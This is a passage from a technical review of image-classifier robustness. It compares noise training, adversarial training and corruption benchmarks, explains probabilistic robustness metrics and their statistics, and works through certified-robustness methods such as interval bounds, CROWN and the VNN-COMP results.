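This method falls between noise training and adversarial training, because the adversary chooses the worst distribution of noise but cannot tailor a change to each image. The learned noise was far more damaging than Gaussian noise, fooling an ordinary ResNet-50 at a median L2 length of 15.7, compared with 39.0 for Gaussian noise. After training on learned noise, the median rose to 95.4 for learned noise and 136.7 for Gaussian noise.

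The benefit on ImageNet-C was much smaller.

| Training | All 15 corruptions | Without the three noises |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Tuned Gaussian noise | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Learned noise, separate pixels | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| Learned noise, linked neighbours | 50.4% | 47.0% |
| AugMix | 48.3% | 50.4% |

Learned noise gained 1.7 points over tuned Gaussian noise, but only 0.6 points when noise corruptions are excluded. Letting neighbouring pixels vary together made the noise look more like snow and raised accuracy on snow from 36% to 39%, but the overall average did not improve. AugMix remained clearly better outside the noise category. Most of Rusak and colleagues' improvement came from tuning the noise level σ and keeping half of the images clean.

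They also measured how much training on noise protects against attacks. Under an L-infinity budget of 0.001, accuracy was 18.1% for the ordinary network, 28.1% after Gaussian training, 28.6% after training on learned noise and 58.5% after adversarial training. This supports the direction of the link that Ford and colleagues proposed. But that budget is only a quarter of one brightness step, about a sixteenth of the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet, so the gain from noise training doesn't show useful protection against an attacker.

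### A broken defence that still helped

A defence that fails against attackers can still help against everyday changes. Adversarial logit pairing trains a network to give similar outputs for a picture and an attacked copy of it. Other researchers had already bypassed this defence when Hendrycks and Dietterich used Tiny ImageNet-P to test a public ResNet-50 trained this way. The benchmark contains short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame, for example by shifting one pixel or brightening.

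The main measure is the flip probability, the share of steps at which the predicted label changes. If a network labels the frames of a five-frame sequence "dog, dog, cat, dog, dog", the label changes at two of the four steps, so the flip probability is 50%. For noise, the comparison is with the clean first frame. Adversarial logit pairing cut the flip probability by 41% in relative terms.

Flip probability measures stability, not correctness, so a network that gives the same answer for every image has a perfect score. Rusak and colleagues cite the 41% result as a gain on Tiny ImageNet-C, the matching corruption benchmark, but it comes from the sequences, whose changes are much milder. The result is therefore weak evidence about robustness to severe corruptions such as thick fog.

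Ford and colleagues suggested treating a new defence as suspicious if it does not improve robustness to noise. Adversarial logit pairing also shows a limit of this check. It made the network's answers steadier under noise and many other everyday changes, but attackers still beat it, so improvement on such changes is not enough to show that a defence works against attacks.

### Noise, fog and contrast

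The averages hide a consistent pattern. The next table shows the CIFAR-10 results of Kireev and colleagues alongside those that Rusak and colleagues obtained for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from another laboratory. Each entry is the accuracy averaged over the five severities.

| Corruption | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, L2 budget 0.1 | CIFAR-10, L2 budget 0.5 | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, adversarial |
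|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 29.3% | 20.5% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 77.2% | 81.5% | 26.8% | 30.8% |
| Pixelation | 76.7% | 89.9% | 86.5% | 44.8% | 53.4% |
| JPEG | 79.3% | 90.2% | 86.7% | 53.4% | 56.3% |
| Brightness | 93.3% | 92.0% | 85.4% | 68.0% | 51.1% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 39.1% | 7.8% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 45.8% | 5.8% |
| All 15 | 74.6% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 39.2% | 29.1% |

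Adversarial training lowered accuracy under fog and low contrast in every comparison, and on ImageNet it left the network almost unusable under these corruptions. The accuracy of a deeper network, ResNet-152, trained with a different form of adversarial training, fell from 49.1% to 4.6% in fog and from 42.8% to 9.3% under low contrast. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under these corruptions dropped even at the smallest L2 budget, 0.01, and fell steadily as the budget increased.

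The protection from adversarial training does not carry over to fog and low contrast, probably because these corruptions shrink the important differences in a picture, and adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small differences. Suppose an edge separates pixels of brightness 0.3 from pixels of 0.7. If the contrast drops to a tenth, the difference across the edge shrinks from 0.4 to 0.04. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move each side by 0.031, enough to erase or reverse the edge. A network that has learned to give the same answer despite such attacks cannot rely on edges that faint. This fits Yin and colleagues' finding that training on noise or attacks makes networks depend more on the low frequencies that fog disturbs.

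The loss of accuracy in fog can be avoided, at least on small pictures. AdvProp mixes clean and attacked pictures but normalizes the two groups separately inside the network. On CIFAR-10-C, its accuracy was 88.2% in fog, compared with 88.5% for ordinary training, and averaged 82.9% over all 15 corruptions. But its accuracy in Gaussian noise was 77.0%, about six points below that of the network with an L2 budget of 0.1, and it still lost about eight points under low contrast.

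Whether adversarial training also protects against noise depends on the network. It helped greatly on CIFAR-10 and in the five-class experiment of Laugros and colleagues. On the full ImageNet, it lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy in Gaussian noise by nine points and left the ResNet-152's almost unchanged. But when an AlexNet was trained against a single pattern added to every picture, its accuracy rose from 11.4% to 20.1% in noise and fell from 18.1% to 4.3% in fog.

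Some of the ImageNet losses reflect lower clean accuracy, which adversarial training reduced from 76.1% to 60.5% in the ResNet-50. As a share of clean accuracy, the network's average accuracy under corruption fell only from 52% to 48%, compared with the ten-point drop in the table. In fog, however, the share fell from 60% to 10%, so lower clean accuracy explains very little of that loss. The developers of both ImageNet networks also chose their training budgets to resist attacks, and the Kireev sweep suggests that smaller budgets would have done less harm.

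Results on MNIST were similar. Rusak and colleagues tested three adversarially robust networks on MNIST-C, a set of corrupted digits, and all three scored below ordinary networks of the same design. The best known, from Madry and colleagues, scored 75.6%, compared with 86.9% for its ordinary counterpart. Training the same design on images with added Gaussian noise raised the ordinary network's score to 92.4%.

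### Misleading backgrounds and human categories

Besides noise and fog, distribution shift can come from spurious correlations, which are patterns that go with the right answer in training but may not elsewhere. For example, if most waterbirds in the training photographs appear in front of water, a network may learn to recognize the water and then misclassify a duck in a field.

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (January 2026), Wang, Pan and Wang studied how small attack budgets affect this problem. They reduced each example to a core feature, which always matches the label, and a spurious feature, which matches the label in, say, 95% of training examples but only half of test examples. They trained a linear classifier, used it to attack the training data, trained a second classifier on the attacked data and compared the two classifiers on the test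 set.

Earlier work had reported that adversarial training makes models rely more on spurious features. Wang, Pan and Wang found exceptions. Training with L-infinity attacks improved test accuracy when the spurious correlation was moderate, and also when it was strong but the core feature separated the classes more clearly than the spurious one. When the correlation was strong and the spurious feature separated the classes more clearly, training with either L-infinity or L2 attacks could reduce accuracy. Training with L2 attacks did not consistently improve accuracy.

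A rough example with an exaggerated budget helps explain the role of clarity. In this example, the class averages lie at +3 and −3 on the core feature and at +1 and −1 on the spurious one. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.5 moves both features by the same amount. For a typical example, that removes a sixth of the core signal and half of the spurious one, which pushes the second classifier toward the core feature. If the spurious signal were the stronger one, the same attack would push the classifier toward the spurious feature.

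The study used artificial data and linear classifiers, and standard adversarial training on the same data gave matching results. Wang, Pan and Wang acknowledge that it is hard to measure how clearly each feature separates the classes in real photographs, so a tester cannot easily tell which case applies to a given network. The result is still another reason to distrust any general rule that adversarial training helps or harms performance under distribution shift.

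A more ambitious hope is that adversarial training makes a network recognize images as people do. The network should then handle any change that people can handle, including changes nobody has tested. Laugros and colleagues mentioned this possibility in 2019 because adversarially trained networks seemed to rely on the same parts of a picture as people. In November 2026, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested this possibility directly in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*.

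One study took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures, each of which made two of the classifiers disagree sharply. For example, one might answer "lion" and the other "container ship". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judgments for each picture. Depending on the classifier, its answers matched people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures designed around it, while the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice about 86% of the time.

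The figures near 50% are limited evidence because the average over the four classifiers had to be 50%. When two classifiers always disagree on a two-way choice, exactly one of them matches a person's answer each time. One classifier could still have matched people well while others matched them poorly, but none did. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to create the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. A classifier's agreement with participants was not significantly related to its accuracy under PGD.

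Reznik and colleagues tested only adversarially trained classifiers, so their study cannot show whether such training brings networks closer to human judgment or takes them further away. Their pictures also lie far outside the norm budgets, where adversarial training provides no guarantee. But fog lies outside those budgets too, and the study does not support the idea that a robust network will handle fog because people can.

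### What one score implies about the other

A tester can learn very little from a classifier's corruption score about how it will perform under attack. In the L-infinity sweep, the network with ordinary training scored 74.5% on CIFAR-10-C, and the one adversarially trained at 8/255 scored 73.8%. Yet under attack at 8/255, an ordinary network classifies nothing correctly, while an adversarially trained one keeps much of its accuracy.

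Accuracy in Gaussian noise is somewhat more informative about adversarial robustness, mainly when it is low. If a network often makes errors in mild noise, an attacker can usually find a small change to the input that causes one. But a network that makes few errors in noise can still be easy to attack, as every network trained only on noise or everyday changes has been.

Networks with high robust accuracy may do better or worse than ordinary ones on corrupted images, depending on the corruption. On small images like those in CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network will probably do better than an ordinary one under noise, pixelation and JPEG compression. On larger photographs, even the gain under noise is uncertain. In fog and low contrast, the adversarially trained network will probably do worse, especially if it was trained with a large perturbation budget. It therefore helps to know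 the budget and norm used in training, the clean accuracy, and a separate score for each corruption. Someone choosing a classifier for foggy roads should treat high robust accuracy as a reason to test it in fog before buying it.

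## Probabilistic robustness: how often a random change causes an error

Probabilistic robustness lies between robust accuracy and corruption accuracy. Like robust accuracy, it limits perturbations to the attacker's budget, but it measures how often a random one causes an error.

### Scores for one image and for a test set

The score for an image x, PR(x), is the probability that the model still labels it correctly after a random perturbation, and the error rate is p = 1 − PR(x). The perturbation is usually drawn uniformly from an L-infinity ball of radius ε, so each pixel value changes independently by a random amount between −ε and ε.

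For a test set, the mean score is the average of PR(x) over the images, and the thresholded score is the share of images for which PR(x) is at least 1 − ρ. Suppose three images have PR(x) values of 100%, 99.5% and 60%. The mean score is 86.5%. With a tolerance ρ of 1%, two images pass, so the thresholded score is 67%. With a tolerance of 0.1%, only the first passes, so the thresholded score is 33%.

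Robey and colleagues proposed the thresholded score because they believed that a few rare perturbations cause most of the accuracy loss in adversarial training. They proved a version of this for linear classifiers that separate two bell-shaped clusters of data, with perturbations drawn uniformly from an L2 budget. For any tolerance above zero, the accuracy loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of input values, but at zero tolerance it does not shrink. The loss shrinks when the tolerance is above zero because random changes mostly cancel out, as they do for the linear frog classifier. For a CIFAR-10 picture, a random change of length ε typically moves it only about ε/55 towards the decision boundary.

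They also devised a training method for this goal, which draws random perturbations of each training image and lowers the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of them. With 20 draws and a ρ of 10%, it would train on the worst two. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the resulting network had a thresholded score of 88.55% at a tolerance of 1%, compared with 82.32% for adversarial training with PGD and 79.17% for ordinary training. Its accuracy under a PGD attack was 0.71%, so the method provides almost no protection against an attacker.

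### How many random draws are enough

The simplest way to estimate an error rate is to draw n random perturbations, count the k that cause an error and divide k by n. This works well for common errors but takes many draws for rare ones, because the relative precision depends on the number of errors found. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 errors, so measuring a rate of one in a million that precisely takes about 100 million draws.

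Often a tester finds no errors at all. That does not prove that the error rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate can plausibly be. If the true rate is p, the probability that n independent draws all give the right answer is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

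p ≈ 3/n

If a hundred random draws produce no errors, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million error-free draws. If one error turns up in n draws, the upper limit rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the same claim takes about 4.7 million draws. The tester must also choose n in advance, because restarting the count after each error will eventually produce an error-free run from almost any model.

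The strength of the evidence also depends on how many trials are independent. Suppose a tester draws 300 perturbations of each of 10,000 test images and finds no error in the 3 million results. The average error rate on those images is then probably below one in a million. For new images, however, the tester has only 10,000 independent trials. The model could still get up to about 0.03% of new images wrong under nearly every perturbation, which would make the overall error rate 300 times higher than one in a million.

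Published thresholded scores use far fewer draws. Robey and colleagues used 100 per image, as have later studies. At a tolerance of 1%, an image passes if it has at most one error in 100 draws. An image with a true error rate of 2% therefore wrongly passes about 40% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.5% wrongly fails about 9% of the time. Confirming a rate below 1% for a single image with 95% confidence takes 299 error-free draws. The mean score is much less affected because sampling errors largely cancel out over thousands of images.

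### Splitting a rare error into common steps

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted multi-level splitting, which physicists had used since the 1950s, to estimate more quickly how often very rare errors occur. The method treats a rare event as a sequence of more common ones and needs a number that indicates how close the model is to an error. For a classifier, this is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. The number is negative while the answer is right and reaches zero when the answer changes.

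1. Draw 10,000 random perturbations and calculate this number, the margin, for each.
2. Keep the tenth with the highest margins. The lowest margin among them becomes the current level.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, and reject any step that leaves the budget or takes the margin below the current level. The copies spread out over the part of the budget that is at least this close to an error.
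5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply together the fractions that survived each round.

Suppose the true error rate is 3 in a million. The first 10,000 samples will probably contain no errors. But if each of five rounds keeps only the tenth of the samples closest to the boundary, about 30% of the samples in the sixth round will cause an error. The estimated error rate is then 0.1⁵ × 0.3 = 0.000003.

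If errors are ten times rarer, this splitting procedure needs one more round, whereas simple sampling needs ten times as many draws. Webb and colleagues moved each copy 1,000 times per round, so each round takes about 10 million evaluations of the network. At an error rate of 3 in a million, splitting takes about 50 million evaluations, and simple sampling takes about 33 million to find 100 errors. At 3 in a billion, splitting takes about 80 million and simple sampling about 33 billion.

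Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a six-input network that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network is small enough to verify exactly, and software had already determined which of 500 stated properties it could violate. Simple sampling with 10 billion draws per property missed 8 of the 172 properties it could violate. Splitting found violations of all 172 and none of the other 328. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with about three minutes for simple sampling. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, the two methods agreed wherever errors were common enough for simple sampling to find them.

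Splitting needs the model's class scores, so a tester who sees only the final label cannot use it in this form. The copies must also spread out properly, which took more moves per round for CIFAR-10 images than for the smaller MNIST images. If no error exists, the level never reaches zero. The program therefore stops once its running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and reports an error probability of zero, which is strong statistical evidence but not a proof.

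### Does adversarial training improve it for free?

PRBench is the largest comparison of training methods by this measure. Zhang and colleagues tested 229 models, covering 13 training methods, ten network designs and seven datasets, from MNIST to a 50-class subset of ImageNet. The next table gives some of their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each radius is the L-infinity size of the random perturbations, which are drawn uniformly, and 0.03 stands for 8/255. The scores are means over images that the network classifies correctly before any change.

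| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Probabilistic robustness at 0.03 | Probabilistic robustness at 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| Worst random draws | 89.91% | 0.0% | 98.67% | 68.27% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.55% | 44.77% | 99.63% | 94.72% |

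"Worst random draws" is Robey and colleagues' method. Zhang and colleagues built KL-PGD, a variant, for comparison. Like TRADES, it searches for the change that shifts the network's predictions most, but it then trains on the attacked image in the ordinary way.

Adversarial training has the highest scores at both radii. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it generally produces probabilistic robustness as a by-product, and suggest that there may be little practical need for methods that target probabilistic robustness directly. They also note that training on random noise raises probabilistic robustness but leaves the network defenceless against AutoAttack.

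The first conclusion depends on which images the score includes. The adversarially trained network misclassifies 16% of images before any change, and the benchmark leaves these out. Multiplying each score by clean accuracy counts them as failures. The next table does this for four radii and adds a network trained on Gaussian noise.

| Training | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
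| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.2% | 85.7% | 84.5% | 82.9% |

At the radius used in training, 0.03, ordinary training now beats PGD training by nine points. At 0.12, where each value can move by about 31 brightness steps, PGD training leads by 35 points. Gaussian noise training matches or beats PGD training at every radius. It takes about as long per pass through the data as ordinary training, while PGD training takes ten times as long. KL-PGD does better than Gaussian noise training at 0.12 but worse at the three smaller radii.

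Multiplying by clean accuracy understates the scores, because noise occasionally corrects a wrong answer, but the effect is probably small. Robey and colleagues measured accuracy directly on randomly perturbed copies of all test images at 8/255, and got 91.31% for ordinary training and 84.15% for PGD training. Those figures are close to the products in the table, and the order is the same.

Zhang and colleagues leave out misclassified images because they do not count consistent errors as robustness. That is a good reason to give these images no credit, but not to drop them. A paper they cite says the robustness of a misclassified image should be zero, which would keep it in the average. They also note that the code of Robey and colleagues includes these images, and describe this as a possible inconsistency. But the formula in Robey and colleagues compares each answer with the correct label,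 so a network that is consistently wrong on an image fails on it.

PRBench's figures for overfitting seem to use all images. For PGD training, Zhang and colleagues report that probabilistic robustness at 0.03 is 11.4 points higher on training images than on test images. If the test score were 99.63%, the training score would be 111%, which is impossible. The gap makes sense only if the test score is about 83.5%, as in the second table.

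The advantage of adversarial training at large radii also depends on the network. PRBench includes several vision transformers that were pretrained on other images before the CIFAR-10 experiments. For the largest, ViT-Large, ordinary training gives 98.46% clean accuracy and a score of 88.07% at radius 0.12, or 86.7% of all test images. PGD training gives 87.85% clean accuracy and a score of 97.46%, or 85.6% of all test images. The ordinarily trained model is therefore slightly ahead over all test images even under heavy noise, although AutoAttack still reduces its accuracy to zero. For the next size down, ViT-Base, PGD training is ahead by about four points.

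Steadier answers under random noise can fairly be called "free" for a developer who has already chosen adversarial training to protect against attackers. A developer who cares only about random noise would lose about 11 points of clean accuracy and need much more computation with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, that developer could do as well or better at most of these radii with Gaussian noise.

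### Tower robustness

Mu and Lim propose a score without a tolerance, which they call tower robustness and offer as a pre-deployment metric. They draw a random image from the data, then a random perturbation within the budget, and define the score as the probability that the model classifies the result correctly:

tower robustness = P( f(x + δ) = y ), with both x and δ drawn at random

Tower robustness is the same as the mean score, except that it includes misclassified images. It is named after the tower law of probability, under which averaging group averages gives the overall average if each group is weighted by its share of the total. If half of all images have a PR(x) of 100% and the other half 80%, tower robustness is 90%.

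Probabilistic robustness is also ordinary accuracy on noisy data. Mu and Lim themselves show that adding a random perturbation to a random image is equivalent to drawing an image from a slightly blurred version of the original data distribution. A tester can therefore add one random perturbation to each test image and count the correct answers. Robey and colleagues reported the same quantity three years before Mu and Lim, as accuracy on augmented data, and the second table approximates it.

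The equivalence makes the score simple to estimate. With 10,000 images and a score of 90%, the usual 95% interval is about 0.6 points either side. Mu and Lim instead derive limits from a thresholded score. If q is the share of images that pass a statistical test at tolerance ρ, and α is the test's permitted error rate, then tower robustness lies between

(1 − ρ)(q − α)/(1 + α)  and  1 − ρ + ρq/(1 − α)

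With ρ = 10%, α = 5% and q = 90%, these limits are about 73% and 99.5%. They are much looser than the direct estimate and need many draws per image instead of one.

Testers should prefer an exact binomial test to an approximate one when samples are small, as Mu and Lim recommend, but their example does not support this. With 2 errors in 30 draws, the approximate interval for the error rate runs from about 1.5% to 19%. They argue that the approximate method would wrongly accept that the error rate is at most 1%, because the lower limit is above 1%. But a lower limit above 1% is evidence against that claim. A tester could accept it only if the upper limit were below 1%, so neither method accepts it here.

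Tower robustness doesn't require an arbitrary tolerance, and proving that some images are robust gives a valid lower bound on it. But a model that makes occasional errors on every image can have the same tower robustness as one that always fails on a few. At small budgets, tower robustness is also nearly the same as clean accuracy. Robey and colleagues' PGD-trained network has 84.38% accuracy on clean images and 84.15% on randomly perturbed ones. A buyer who ranked networks by tower robustness at 8/255 would prefer the ordinarily trained network to the PGD-trained one, even though attacks on the ordinary network almost always succeed.

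### Training against a distribution of attacks

Adversarial training focuses on the worst perturbation it can find, which may not be the best way to reduce the share of perturbations that are harmful. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) instead train on a sample of harmful perturbations. To generate them, they start from random noise and take 100 steps that bring the image closer to the original while raising the classifier's loss, adding a little noise at each step. During training, they give slightly less weight to the attacked images with the highest loss so that extreme cases do not dominate.

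The table compares this method with PGD training for a ResNet-18. The random perturbations have a scale of 0.2, much larger than those in training.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Probabilistic robustness at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 77.03% |
| CIFAR-10, new method | 82.44% | 32.53% | 80.62% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 54.50% | 22.48% | 46.90% |
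| CIFAR-100, new method | 53.54% | 17.50% | 59.78% |

The gain over PGD training is small on CIFAR-10 and large on CIFAR-100. At a scale of 0.1, it is only 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on CIFAR-100. Some scores at that scale are higher than the network's clean accuracy, so they seem to count only images that the network classifies correctly before the random change. Counting the other images as failures would not change which method scores higher at a scale of 0.2, but at 0.1 both methods would score about 48.6% on CIFAR-100.

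In exchange, the network loses 13 points of accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and five on CIFAR-100. Training takes about seven minutes per pass through CIFAR-10 on one high-end graphics card. The weighting, the main theoretical contribution, has mixed effects. Without it, the score at 0.2 is 79.81% on CIFAR-10 and 59.83% on CIFAR-100, so for this network most or all of the gain comes from how the program samples attacks. For a wider network on CIFAR-100, the weighting adds about three points.

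The main comparison leaves out networks trained on random noise. PRBench suggests that these are strong competitors at withstanding random perturbations, and they take far less time to train. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the new method is worth the extra training time for anyone who does not also need some protection against attacks.

### Attackers do not draw at random

The main objection to probabilistic robustness is that an attacker searches for errors instead of waiting for them to occur by chance. PRBench's ordinary ResNet-18 gives the right answer for 97.64% of random perturbations of the images it classifies correctly, but after AutoAttack it classifies none of the test images correctly. The linear frog classifier is a more extreme case, with about 2 errors in 10 billion random perturbations. A tester would need some 15 billion draws without an error to confirm a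 rate that low, but an attacker who knows the weights can fool the classifier with one calculation and 6.5% of the perturbation budget.

Webb and colleagues acknowledge that when there is a capable adversary, the distance to the nearest error may matter more than how common errors are. The errors may even occupy a region with zero probability, in which case no amount of random sampling will find them.

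A low score can still show that a network is easy to attack. In PRBench, about a tenth of the images that the ordinary network classifies correctly miss the 1% tolerance, meaning that 1% or more of random changes cause an error. For each of these images, 300 random attempts will find an error with at least 95% probability. Someone with no skill and no knowledge of the network could therefore fool it on such an image in a few minutes, if the system allows that many tries.

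A second problem is that the score depends on the choice of distribution, even when there is no attacker. In PRBench, the networks trained with Gaussian noise and with PGD both score about 79.5% of all test images under uniform noise at a radius of 0.12. Under Gaussian noise of the same nominal size, the PGD-trained network scores 76.7% and the other 65.8%. The score also depends on the size of the perturbations. Webb and colleagues tracked an MNIST network during training intended to make it provably robust to changes of up to 0.1. Its probabilistic robustness improved at a radius of 0.2, but at 0.3 it began to decline after about 20 passes through the data.

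Testers usually choose uniform or Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel independently and so almost never produces anything like fog, blur or a shadow. A score of 99.9% under uniform noise is therefore weak evidence about how a camera system will perform in bad weather. The definition does not require independent noise, and Webb and colleagues allow any distribution that a program can sample. A tester could draw random fog thicknesses or exposure times, but it is difficult to find out how often each thickness or exposure time occurs where the system will operate.

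Supporters of the measure reply that some risk always remains. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Nobody is likely to train one that never makes an error, or to prove it if they did, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether the network is safe enough to use. For that decision, an estimate of how often it fails is more useful than knowing only that a failure exists. This argument is convincing for faults that arise by chance, such as sensor noise, provided that the assumed distribution resembles the real one. The estimate does not help with an attacker, who chooses perturbations regardless of how common they are.

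Even when errors occur only by chance, a low error rate per picture can mean frequent errors in use. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour, so a classifier that gets one picture in a million wrong would make an error about once every nine hours of driving. If errors were independent, a car that acts wrongly only after several errors in a row would be much safer. But successive pictures show nearly the same scene in the same light, so one error makes another more likely in the next picture.

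## Certified robustness: proof that no small change alters the answer

Ruling out an adversarial example takes a proof that covers every change within the perturbation budget, which neither attacks nor random draws can provide. Researchers obtain such proofs in two main ways. A verifier uses a trained network's weights to calculate how far its output can move. Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier that takes a vote over noisy copies of the image, and a theorem bounds how much an attacker can shift the vote.

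### Interval bounds on a two-pixel network

Most verifiers handle networks built from ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Suppose an image has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a network with two such neurons calculates

z₁ = x₁ + x₂  and  z₂ = x₁ − x₂

h₁ = max(0, z₁)  and  h₂ = max(0, z₂)

s = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

The network answers "frog" if s is positive and "truck" otherwise. For the image (0.5, 0.5), h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and s is 0.5, so the answer is "frog". To certify this answer for an L-infinity budget ε, a verifier must prove that s stays above zero for every allowed pair of pixel values.

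Interval bound propagation passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. With ε = 0.1, it goes as follows:

1. Each pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. z₁ therefore lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and z₂ between −0.2 and 0.2.
3. h₁ has the same range as z₁, and h₂ lies between 0 and 0.2.
4. s is at least 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the answer is always "frog".

With ε = 0.15, the same steps give h₁ ≥ 0.7, h₂ ≤ 0.3 and s ≥ −0.1. This bound is inconclusive because s may never fall that low. h₁ is smallest when both pixels are dark, while h₂ is largest when x₁ is bright and x₂ is dark. The calculation combines these two worst cases even though x₁ cannot be dark and bright at once. In a deep network, this slack builds up from layer to layer.

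### Linear bounds and splitting

CROWN, a method from 2018, reduces the slack by keeping the pixels in the formula. It encloses each uncertain ReLU between two straight lines. With ε = 0.15, z₂ runs from −0.3 to 0.3, and the line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph is never below it:

h₂ ≤ 0.5 · z₂ + 0.15

Since z₁ is always positive here, h₁ equals x₁ + x₂. Substituting both into the formula for s gives

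s ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.15 − 0.5 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.65

This is smallest when both pixels are 0.35, where it equals 0.05. CROWN therefore proves a case that interval bounds could not.

With ε = 0.2, CROWN's bound is −0.1, which is again inconclusive. Branch and bound then splits the problem into two easier cases by the sign of z₂. If z₂ is positive or zero, h₂ equals x₁ − x₂, so s = 2x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.1. If z₂ is negative, h₂ is zero and s = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is also at least 0.1. The answer is "frog" in both cases, so the proof is complete.

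| ε | Interval bound on s | CROWN bound | Bound after splitting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Intervals are enough |
| 0.15 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | CROWN is enough |
| 0.20 | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0.10 | Needs splitting |
| 0.30 | −0.70 | −0.40 | −0.10 | Real adversarial example |

In the last row, splitting leads to an actual image, (0.2, 0.2), that scores −0.1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if everything it claims to prove is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. Interval bounds and CROWN are sound but incomplete. Adding branch and bound makes them complete, given enough time.

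### Why large networks are hard to verify

Splitting on one neuron produces two cases, and splitting on k neurons can produce 2ᵏ, so a network with 100 uncertain neurons could need about 10³⁰ cases. Good verifiers discard most of them early, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. The problem is NP-complete for the most common networks and properties (Szász and colleagues; Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*).

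Manino built a set of test problems for verifiers by translating logic puzzles into ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The task in each puzzle is to make a formula true by setting each variable to true or false. The formula has a solution exactly when some input gives the network a certain output. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody has found a method that does.

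The result concerns the hardest cases, so a particular large network may still have quick proofs. In the two-pixel example, h₁ needed no splitting because z₁ stayed positive. Most neurons in a large network also need no splitting if the budget is small enough. Verifying a large network therefore usually means using a tiny budget, accepting that some questions will time out, or training the network so that its bounds stay tight. Manino and colleagues report that networks with more than a few million neurons remain hard to verify in practice.

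### What verifiers can solve

VNN-COMP is an annual competition that tests verifiers on the same problems under time limits. Each problem consists of a network and a property, which the verifier must prove or refute with a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main track in July 2026 had 3,373 problems in 24 groups. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with a version of CROWN that adjusts the slopes of its lines to tighten the bounds. It solved 3,164 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

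| Networks | Weights | Inputs | Property | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Limits on turn advice over ranges of flight states | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 30 | Same class for a sentence and its rewordings | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Same label after small changes | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Same label within 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
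| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | Same label after changes to one or more pixels | 18 of 18 |

The sentence filters make up almost a third of all the problems, so the 94% is weak evidence about large image classifiers. The winner solved every problem for the largest network, but some of those problems allow changes to only one pixel. The transformers were much harder, even though they have nearly 2,000 times fewer weights than that network. They contain more complicated operations than ReLU, and the people who set the problems had removed the ones that simple linear bounds could prove.

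Results on the aircraft networks show how much splitting helps. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses linear bounds without splitting, proved 54 of the 186 properties. The winner proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47.

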